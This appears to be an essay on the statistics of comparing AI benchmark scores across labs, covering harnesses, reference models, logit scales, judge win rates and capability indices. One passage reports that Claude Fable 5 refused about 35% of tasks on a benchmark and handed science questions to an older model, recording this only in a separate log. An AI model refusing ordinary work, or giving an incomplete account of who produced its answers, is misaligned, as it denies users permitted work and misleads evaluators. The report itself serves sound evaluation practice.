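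Much of the difference between harnesses came from runs that ended without an answer. On the two kinds of task where Wang and colleagues could check this, answer rates for one model differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. If a lab publishes its answer rate, readers can more easily recognise this kind of lab effect.

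The pattern is similar in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information. Averaged over nine models, each harness shifted scores by between −0.7 and +0.6 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 5.3 points between harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers a wider range of benchmarks. Its range of average effects on scores was 5.2 times as wide across eight models as across four harnesses.

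Some effects are larger. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.4. Replacing the smaller HY4 Flash with HY4 in a fixed harness added only 5.1 points. The harness comparison used one model, so it doesn't show whether other models would have gained as much. The same limit applies to the scaffold effects that Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified.

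All these studies vary only the harness, but real labs also differ in how they grade answers and how they connect to the model. Connecting to every model through the same standard interface can still favour some models, because it lowers some scores far more than others. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer programming interface, while the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gain on another agent test, tau-bench, from using its own interface instead of the standard one.

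### A large common shift on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. Its results show when absolute scores fail. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older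 GPT-5.6 Sol also improved, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

The three gains are 37, 30 and 25 points. Their average, about 31 points, is evidence about τ because all three models share it. The differences between the gains are evidence about ω. Treating the two setups as two labs picked at random gives estimates of about 22 points for τ and about 4 for ω. With σ, ρ and λ as before, the standard uncertainty would be about 32 points for an absolute comparison between such labs and about 9 for a comparison using linked leads.

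These estimates are crude because they rest on one pair of setups and three models from one company, and OpenAI tested Sol on a different set of games. Models from other companies might gain much less, which would make τ smaller and ω larger. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize connected to OpenAI's models through an outdated interface. If it did, the standard harness may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models more than those of their rivals.

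Comparing absolute scores across the two setups can reverse a ranking. The Decoder reported on OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's verified score is 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so Sol's 38.3% puts it 8 points ahead. But Sol's official score, from the standard harness, was 7.8%, which puts it 22 points behind.

Relative scores can have the same error if the two models ran in different setups. Subtracting Sol's official 7.8% from GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% gives a lead of 92 points, but the lead is 55 points when both models use the standard harness.

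The simplest remedy is to say which setup produced each score. If readers know that two labs both used the standard harness, only the labs' other differences can affect the comparison, so disclosure makes τ smaller. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day. ARC Prize has said its leaderboard will show labeled results from both harnesses from now on.

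The label should include the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

### Which benchmarks and reference models labs choose

All of these comparisons need a benchmark that both labs report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, so two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time.

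Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at technical documents such as model cards, which may contain more results. But a buyer who relies on announcements will often find no benchmark that both labs reported. In that case, the buyer can't compare the new models using either absolute scores or a link between the reference models, because the two labs measured different things.

Labs also choose reference models to suit what they want to say about a particular release. The natural choice is often the developer's previous model, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives both models' raw scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%. If it had given only "+6.9 points", a reader comparing Astra with a rival's model would have needed to know how Sol compared with the rival's reference model.

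A developer that always compares with its previous model changes its reference at every release, so a reader who wants the progress over several generations has to add up the leads. With σ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and ω = 1, each lead has a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points. If the labs' runs are independent, the sum of four leads has a standard uncertainty of 4.9 points. With absolute scores from a stable setup, the reader could subtract the first model's score from the last one's, and the difference would have a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points.

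A comparison can also be biased when one lab uses its own older model as the reference and the other uses a rival's. The formulas treat lab-by-model effects as random, but labs tune their setups to their own models. Suppose this tuning adds 3 points to the score of any model from the lab's own family and nothing to others. Lab A compares X with its own previous model, so both scores gain 3 points and the tuning cancels. Lab B compares Y with a rival's model, so Y's lead includes the full 3 points. Linked leads then favour Y by 3 points. The absolute scores of X and Y both include the 3 points, so their difference is unbiased.

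### Reference models that change or disappear

A link is useful only if its R1 is the same model that lab A tested. If the developer improves R1 by 3 points after lab A's run, and an independent lab then measures the link, the comparison will favour X by 3 points. Repeating the link measurement reduces λ but not this error. As with the lithium carbonate that absorbed carbon dioxide, you can't tell from the readings alone whether the reference changed or one of the labs was biased.

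Sometimes a model other than the one named gave some of the answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It classed science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The handover was recorded in a separate log entry, not in the response, so the evaluators made two comparisons with other models, one on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and one on tasks where Opus 4.8 wrote some or all of the response.

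A lab that overlooked those log entries would have used a mixture of two models as its reference. Opus 4.8's share of the answers would be larger on a benchmark with more biology, so a link measured on one benchmark would not hold for another.

Public weights protect labs from changes a reference model's developer might make, but most labs still depend on a company to run the model. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers and found that each model's GPQA Diamond score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort. These problems affected newer models more, and providers tend to fix them over time. A lab that tests a reference model in its first week may therefore get a lower score than an independent lab that measures the link months later, even though the weights are identical. To guard against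 this, a lab can publish the exact version of the reference model, the provider and the test date.

Withdrawing a reference model does less damage than changing it silently, because everyone can see the withdrawal and existing links remain valid. If no one tested R1 against R2 before one was withdrawn, a reader can still link them through a third model that other labs tested against each. If each of those two links has a standard uncertainty of 2 points, λ is 2.8. In the worked example, this raises the uncertainty of the linked comparison from 4.0 to 4.5 points and the break-even value of τ from 2.2 to 2.6.

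### What the reference model's raw score adds

A lab that has calculated a lead already knows the reference model's score, so it can publish "X 75%, R1 70%" instead of "+5 points". If both labs do this, readers can compare the absolute scores of X and Y or use a link if there is one, and they still have the absolute scores if a reference model is later withdrawn. If a lab publishes only the score of X, readers can make only the absolute comparison. They need a shared reference or a link to compare X with Y at all when the lab publishes only the lead.

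With all four raw scores and a link, a reader can also do better than either method by averaging the two results:

estimate = (1 − w)·(absolute difference) + w·(linked difference)

The weight that minimises the error is

w = 2τ²/[2τ² + 2σ²(1 − ρ) + 2ω² + λ²].

When τ is zero, w is zero and the reader should ignore the reference models. As τ grows, w approaches 1. At the break-even point, w is one half. In the worked example, each method alone then has a standard uncertainty of 4.0 points, but their average has one of 3.3 because their errors are partly independent. At τ = 4, the best weight is 0.76, and the weighted average has a standard uncertainty of 3.7 points, compared with 4.0 for the linked leads and 6.2 for the absolute scores. In the opening case, the absolute scores put A's model 3 points behind and the linked leads put it 1 point ahead. Equal weights put it 1 point behind, with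 a standard uncertainty of 3.3 points.

The reader needs an estimate of τ to choose the weight, and the raw reference scores also help with that. Lab A measured R1 at 70% and lab B measured R2 at 75%, a gap of 5 points, while the independent lab found a gap of 1 point. Even without any lab effect, sampling error, lab-by-model effects and the error of the link would produce a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the observed discrepancy of 4 points is unsurprising. A discrepancy of 15 points would suggest that the two labs' setups differ greatly and that the reader should rely mainly on the linked leads. The reader could not make this check if the labs had published only their leads.

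## Where score differences do not add up

The formulas for comparing labs assume that a generous setup adds about the same number of points to every model's score, whether that score is low or high. That can't hold near 100%, where there is little left to add. With win rates, the assumption fails even in the middle of the scale.

### Ceilings and floors

Suppose a lab gives its models better tools, and this multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that scores 90% has odds of 9. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit:

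logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, while scores of 90% and 10% have logits of 2.20 and −2.20. Multiplying the odds by 1.65 always adds 0.5 to the logit, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting score.

| Score in the standard setup | Score with 0.5 logits added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 70% | 79.4% | 9.4 |
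| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 |

Real setups can differ by nearly this much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The gap is 0.38 logits.

Suppose two labs have equally good new models, which would both score 90% in the standard setup. Both labs use the same reference model, which would score 50%. One lab uses the standard setup and reports a lead of 40 points. The other uses the generous setup, measures 94% and 62%, and reports a lead of 32 points. A reader who compares the leads will conclude that the first lab's model is 8 points better. Comparing the absolute scores, 90% and 94%, would give an error of only 4 points. Subtracting the reference score doubles the error, even though the labs share a reference model and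 the example has no sampling error.

A small lab effect of d logits changes a score p, written as a proportion, by about d·p(1 − p). A reference model's score of 50% therefore changes by about 0.25d, while a new model's score above about 85% changes by less than half as much. Subtracting the reference score then makes the lab effect larger. A lab effect that is the same for all models in logits becomes partly a lab-by-model effect (ω) when labs report percentage points.

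In logits the shift cancels exactly. The first lab's lead is 2.20 − 0 and the second lab's is 2.70 − 0.50, so both are 2.20.

The remedy costs precision near the ends of the scale. By the law of propagation of uncertainty, the standard error of a logit is the standard error of the score divided by p(1 − p), which gives

u(logit) = 1/√(np(1 − p))

for n independent questions. For 500 questions:

| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
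|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.45 |

As a score approaches 100%, its error shrinks in points but grows in logits. At 99%, the error in logits is almost as large as the shift that logits are meant to remove, and a score of 100% has no finite logit. A nearly perfect score is weak evidence of how good the model is, because so few questions are still hard enough to test it.

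For scores between 30% and 70%, the two scales nearly agree, because p(1 − p) varies only from 0.21 to 0.25. If all the scores in a comparison lie in that range, the formulas in percentage points work well enough.

A lead published without raw scores can't be converted to logits. A lead of "+5 points" is 0.20 logits if it runs from 50% to 55%, and 0.75 if it runs from 90% to 95%. A score difference used to link two reference models can't be converted without raw scores either.

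### Setups that shift some models more than others

Logits only help if the setup's effect really is constant in logits, and it often isn't.

Suppose a faulty harness loses 10% of runs, regardless of the model. Scores of 50% and 90% become 45% and 81%. The drops are 5 and 9 points, or 0.20 and 0.75 logits, so they are unequal on both scales. The ratio between the scores stays the same, since 90/50 and 81/45 are both 1.8.

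The ARC-AGI-3 results fit logits even worse. The change of setup added 25 points (1.4 logits) to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 37 points (6.4 logits) to GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, so its gain in logits is infinite.

Rewording the questions can raise weak models' scores and lower those of strong models. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Mistral-7B had 37.6% positive drift (wrong answers that became right) and 9.0% negative drift, while strong models mostly lost correct answers. Chance would produce some of this, because a model that scores 93% has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct. But no constant shift, in points or logits, can raise one model's score and lower another's.

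Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average. A plain logit does not adjust for this, so a rise from 25% to 30% counts the same as it would on a test where guessing scores zero.

When questions differ in difficulty, an effect that is constant in logits on every question may not be constant in the total score. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. Adding 0.5 logits on every question raises its average only to 54.6%, a shift of 0.18 logits. A model with a 50% chance on every question would rise to 62.2%. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, avoid this problem by fitting a model in logits to the outcome of each task. They also include a separate interaction between each model and each scaffold, which can't be detected from one lab's total scores.

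A lab that suspects a non-linear setup effect can check by running a weak and a strong model in both setups. It should then subtract scores on whichever scale, points or logits, shows the same gain for both models. If neither does, readers should compare only models with similar scores, where the choice of scale matters least.

### Chaining win rates

Suppose a judge prefers X's answers to R1's 75% of the time, and R1's answers to R2's 75% of the time. If we estimate how often X would beat R2 by adding both 25-point margins to 50%, we get 100%, which would mean that R2 never wins. If we multiply the two win rates instead, we get 56%, which would put X closer to R2 than R1 is.

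The usual answer comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired contests. It gives each competitor i a strength sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The logit of a win rate is then the difference between two strengths, so logits add along a chain of comparisons and odds multiply. A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. X's odds of beating R2 are therefore 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is a win rate of 90%.

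If each of the two win rates comes from 500 independent verdicts, each logit has a standard error of 0.10, and their sum has a standard error of 0.15. At a win rate of 90%, this is about 1.3 percentage points. A direct contest between X and R2 on 500 prompts would have the same error, so using a good link loses little precision here if the Bradley–Terry model is right.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the chain rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. It held well for unrelated models, but votes between related models were more lopsided than it predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, while the rule predicted 60.3% from their results against other models.

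Bakshi and colleagues express the discrepancy as a multiplier on the logit. It was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. The figure for versions falls to about 1.2 if ties count, but it stayed above 1 in every check. A smaller set of newer votes gave results in the same direction.

Shared errors would explain this. The higher the correlation ρ between the quality of two models' answers across prompts, the less the difference in quality varies, and the more consistently the better model wins. This correlation makes a paired comparison of two scores more precise, but it also makes a small advantage look bigger in a win rate.

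This affects a lab that uses its own previous model as the reference. Suppose X beats its predecessor R1 70% of the time, and R1 beats an unrelated model R2 70% of the time. The plain chain rule gives X an 84% win rate against R2. Dividing the first logit by 1.37 lowers this to 81%. If the lab had instead used an unrelated model as strong as R1 as its reference, it would have reported 65% for X instead of 70%.

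More votes do not solve this problem. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two related models gave their win rate to within 3 points, whereas predictions from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off however many votes there were. Certified values set a similar lower limit on error in a chemistry laboratory.

### Verdicts that form a circle

Worse still, X may beat R1, R1 may beat R2, and R2 may beat X. No set of strengths can reproduce those results, so the three models do not fit on a single scale.

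This can happen even if the judge is perfectly consistent on each prompt:

| Prompt | Judge's order, best answer first |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, R1, R2 |
| 2 | R1, R2, X |
| 3 | R2, X, R1 |

X beats R1 on prompts 1 and 3, R1 beats R2 on prompts 1 and 2, and R2 beats X on prompts 2 and 3. Each win rate is 67%. A reader who knew only the first two win rates would predict that X beats R2 80% of the time, but it does so 33% of the time.

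AI judges also contradict themselves on single prompts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) and *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this on chatbot answers. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used document summaries, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used school texts and student essays.

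| Study | What it counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Prompts with contradictory verdicts on three models | 4% to 8% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | The same | 21% to 23% |
| Wang and colleagues, four judges | Sets of five answers with any contradiction, including ties | 15% to 55% |
| Gupta and Kumar, four judges | Triples of summaries that form a circle | 0.8% to 4.1% on average |
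| Brocai and Becker, six judges | Triples of texts that form a strict circle | 0.0% |
| Brocai and Becker, six judges | Triples with a contradiction that involves a tie | 4% to 29% |

Much of the spread comes from whether studies count contradictions per triple or per set. Five answers contain ten triples, so a set of five has ten chances to show a contradiction. Gupta and Kumar compared eight summaries of each document, which makes 56 triples, and found at least one circle in 33% to 67% of documents, even though the average rate per triple was low.

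Most of the contradictions that Wang and colleagues count involve ties. A judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. But a judge who can't see small differences would be expected to give these same verdicts. Brocai and Becker showed each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie, which left no strict circles (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

They also explain why such contradictions have a limited effect. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by the gap in strength between the two texts, so an error on a close pair hardly affects the fit. One small judge, Gemma-3-4B, produced contradictions in 27% to 29% of triples, compared with 11% to 16% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two judges' rankings agreed with the human ranking about equally well. However, the texts came from education, not from competing models, and the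 top of a leaderboard consists largely of close pairs.

Noise does not fully explain the inconsistency. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes contradicted itself even on prompts where the order of the answers did not affect its verdicts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested models' own preferences, a related but different matter, and found more inconsistency in every dataset than any single ordering with independent noise could produce. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), judges with more circular verdicts also had lower estimated reliability.

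Circles in which model A beats B overall, B beats C, and C beats A seem to be rare. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models on the benchmark AlpacaEval and found none when they showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the verdicts. They found a few when they used a random order instead.

The win rates were still not fully consistent with one another. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their contests against each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this were enough to change the rankings. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the reference, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. This is a strict test, since two neighbours of nearly equal strength can fail it by swapping places, but for a buyer choosing between those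 two, the higher-ranked model would have depended on the reference.

A judge's absolute ratings often conflict with its pairwise comparisons, so switching to ratings would not settle such cases. Wang and colleagues had judges rate answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 23% to 37% of pairs, including pairs with equal ratings but a clear winner in the comparison, which a five-point scale makes common.

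### Which reference model to choose

The choice of reference model, or anchor, affects the result. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested which anchors work best. They had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they ranked the models using all the comparisons and treated that ranking as the standard. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

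The best anchors came from the middle of the ranking, and those near the top or bottom did worse. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, whose ranking ordered 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full comparison. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, whose ranking ordered 21 pairs differently. In the detailed results, o3 was the worst anchor under all five judges. On a smaller test with AlpacaEval prompts, the worst of 11 anchors was a weak model, Falcon 40B.

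Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair alike and 0 if half of the pairs disagree. Depending on the judge, the gap between the best and the worst anchor was 0.18 to 0.31. The gap between the best and worst judge was also 0.18, so choosing the anchor mattered at least as much as choosing the judge. (The paper's summary table and its detailed tables give somewhat different correlations, so these gaps are approximate.)

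An extreme anchor does badly because most of its comparisons have the same outcome. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't show which of the others is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

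The loss of information raises the number of prompts a lab needs. If one of two models does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a lab needs 617 informative prompts to detect the difference with 80% probability in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Getting that many takes 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative anchor and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. If the better model does better on 60% of the informative prompts, a total of 251 prompts is enough with the most informative anchor and 341 with o3. A test that also uses the size of each win lowers the total for the 55% case to about 930 with an average anchor, which is still more than the benchmark has.

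Chemists also prefer a standard close to the sample, because calibration errors and uncorrected distortion grow with distance. With win rates, distance also adds random noise, which it does not do with a single isotope standard. A distant anchor pushes every win rate towards 0% or 100%, where estimates of the logit are less precise. By the formula for the logit's standard error, for the same precision in logits, comparing two models that each beat the anchor 95% of the time takes about five times as many prompts as comparing two that each beat it half the time.

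The safer reference model is one similar in strength to the models under test but unrelated to them, since Bakshi and colleagues found inflated win rates for close relatives. The choice has to be updated as the models under test improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that the middle of their ranking is only the middle of the 22 models they ranked, so a comparison of leading models needs a stronger reference model.

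In their data, a small trial with ten prompts and three or more models was enough to predict fairly well how informative each anchor would be. For two or three models, they advise against using an anchor because comparing every pair requires no more comparisons.

### Whether a ranking is enough

One reply is that most readers only want to know which model is better, and a distortion that stretches the scale but keeps the order doesn't change the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues' correction for related models, for example, hardly changed the Arena rankings (rank correlation 0.9999).

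Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, makes the strongest case for this view. The study predicted how agents would do on eight benchmarks from a subset of each benchmark's tasks. The best methods predicted the rankings well under every condition, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less stable, explaining 90% of the variance in the easiest condition, 65% when the agents came from an unfamiliar scaffold, and 54% under random splits of the agents. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that paraphrasing questions lowered accuracy but largely preserved the rankings.

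Rankings were less stable in other tests. *Brittlebench* (2026) padded prompts with quotation marks and newlines, and correlations between the rankings of six open-weight models before and after were as low as 0.63. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by only 14% of the spread between the best and worst of 15 models. Yet Kendall's τ between prompt versions was just 0.68, which means that about 16% of model pairs changed order. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a shift of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 could move one by several places.

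A high rank correlation depends partly on which models were compared. If they range from very weak to very strong, most pairs are so far apart that no plausible distortion will reverse their order. A buyer usually has a shortlist of similar models, where a reversal is much more likely.

The studies also rank different things. Ndzomga ranked agents, each a model with its own fixed scaffold. Hardy and colleagues analysed some of the same leaderboard data and measured the reliability of agent rankings and model rankings separately. Reliability here is the share of variance in the results that reflects lasting differences. It ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models.

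Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. A uniform scaffold effect in logits would not change the order, so the low values come from the lab-by-model effect and noise. Unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because only more scaffolds can average out the lab-by-model effect. For a buyer comparing scores from labs that used different scaffolds, these figures matter more than Ndzomga's.

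Undetected faults can also reorder a leaderboard. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents four errors in the software that ran public agent benchmarks, rather than in the benchmarks' design. Together, these errors were large enough to change published rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that the top places on preference leaderboards can depend on very few votes.

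Even a perfectly stable ranking is not enough for some decisions. A buyer deciding whether a better model is worth twice the price needs to know how much better it is, and a regulator with a limit on violation rates needs to know the actual rate.

The apparent pace of progress can depend on the scale used to measure it. If successive models score 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, the first gain is 15 points and the last is 5, so progress seems to have slowed. In logits, the same gains are 0.69 and 0.75, so progress seems to have sped up slightly. Neither scale is automatically right, because how far a given improvement moves the score also depends on how many easy and hard questions the benchmark contains.

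Comparing results from two labs that use different reference models also requires more than a ranking. Suppose lab A reports that X is better than R1, and lab B reports that Y is better than R2. Even if an independent lab shows conclusively that R2 is better than R1, we can conclude only that X and Y are both better than R1. Whether X is better than Y depends on the sizes of the three gaps, measured on a scale where they add up.

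## Putting models from many labs on one scale

A reader with raw scores from several labs doesn't have to choose between absolute scores and leads. All the readings can go into one fit, with a value for each model and a value for each lab:

reading = model value + lab value + error

A computer then finds the values that come closest to reproducing every published score. In the opening case, lab A measured X at 75% and R1 at 70%, and lab B measured Y at 78% and R2 at 75%. Suppose the independent lab measured R1 at 71% and R2 at 72%. If the lab values are unrestricted, the fit puts X one point ahead of Y, the same result as linking the leads. If all the lab values are set to zero, X is three points behind, as in the comparison of absolute scores. Treating the lab values as random draws with standard deviation τ gives a result in between, closer to the absolute comparison when τ is small and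 closer to the linked leads when τ is large.

A joint fit can also use results that nobody collected for this comparison. If a fourth lab happened to test X and R2, its results would give a second way to compare X with Y. InterCarb's joint fit of several measurement sessions gained precision in a similar way.

The fitted values have no natural zero, because adding 10 points to every model value and subtracting 10 from every lab value leaves the predicted readings unchanged. The analyst has to set the zero by convention, for example by giving one model the value 0.

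### Ability, difficulty and slope

Labs often use different tests, and then the fit also needs a value for how hard each test is. Educational testing has a standard method for this, called item response theory (IRT), which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Its simplest version gives each test-taker an ability C and each question a difficulty D, and sets

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(C − D))

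This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the second competitor. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above.

Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A second version therefore adds a slope α:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

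A test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time with a slope of 1, 88% with a slope of 2, and 62% with a slope of 0.5.

The fit can distinguish a strong model from an easy test. Suppose model X scores 73% on test 1 and model Y scores 50% on test 2. A third model, R, scores 50% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. If both slopes are 1, R's ability equals the difficulty of test 1 and is one unit below the difficulty of test 2. X's ability is one unit above the difficulty of test 1, so it is one unit above R's. Y's ability equals the difficulty of test 2, so it is also one unit above R's. X and Y are therefore equally able, although their scores differ by 23 percentage points.

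With slopes in the equation, the scale needs two conventions instead of one. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the data can't determine the origin. Multiplying all the abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 leaves α(C − D) unchanged, so the data can't determine the unit either. The Celsius scale also needed conventions for its origin and unit, and it got both by assigning 0 degrees to melting ice and 100 degrees to boiling water.

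If all slopes are fixed at 1, as in the simplest version, only the scale's zero point remains to be chosen. Each additional unit of ability then always multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI models is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted the equation with a slope to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores that would exist if every model had taken every benchmark. Here D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and the left side is a model's total score on it. The paper fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

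The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older. Before fitting, it rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known faults in benchmarks. For example, about 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath had errors, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers counts as 40/57, or about 70%.

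Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty to show the effect of the slope. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

Two models fix the published scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 by definition and GPT-5 is 150. If C is a model's capability in the raw fit, then

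ECI = 130 + 20·(C − C(Claude 3.5 Sonnet))/(C(GPT-5) − C(Claude 3.5 Sonnet))

This is the two-standard formula from isotope chemistry. The index reports scores relative to two reference models, although its values look absolute. Epoch AI says that a single value is meaningless without a comparison and that it may revisit the two calibration points. To make values easier to interpret, it publishes curves that convert any ECI into an expected score on each benchmark.

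The method for calculating the error bars has changed since 2025. In the paper, Ho and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis, shifting one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse. The current index uses a Bayesian fit, which produces thousands of plausible sets of values, and reports a 90% interval for each model. The intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have zero width because both models keep their assigned values in every set.

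The equation has no term for the lab, so a lab's setup that raises one score adds to that benchmark's noise, while a setup that raises most of a model's scores also raises its ECI. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 10-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond is 0.54 logits after the correction for guessing. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that corresponds to about 5 ECI points, though the other benchmarks in the fit would reduce the effect on the model's ECI.

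When a model has several results on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI also takes the highest score to capture what the model can do at its best. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so models tested in more settings have a small advantage.

### Use by Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. It renamed this "internal fork" to distinguish it from the public leaderboard, according to the changelog of the Claude Mythos Preview system card (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic fits it to both internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Its values therefore can't be compared directly with the public ones. The index was still in use in November, when Mowshowitz (2026) gave it a section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the latest system card.

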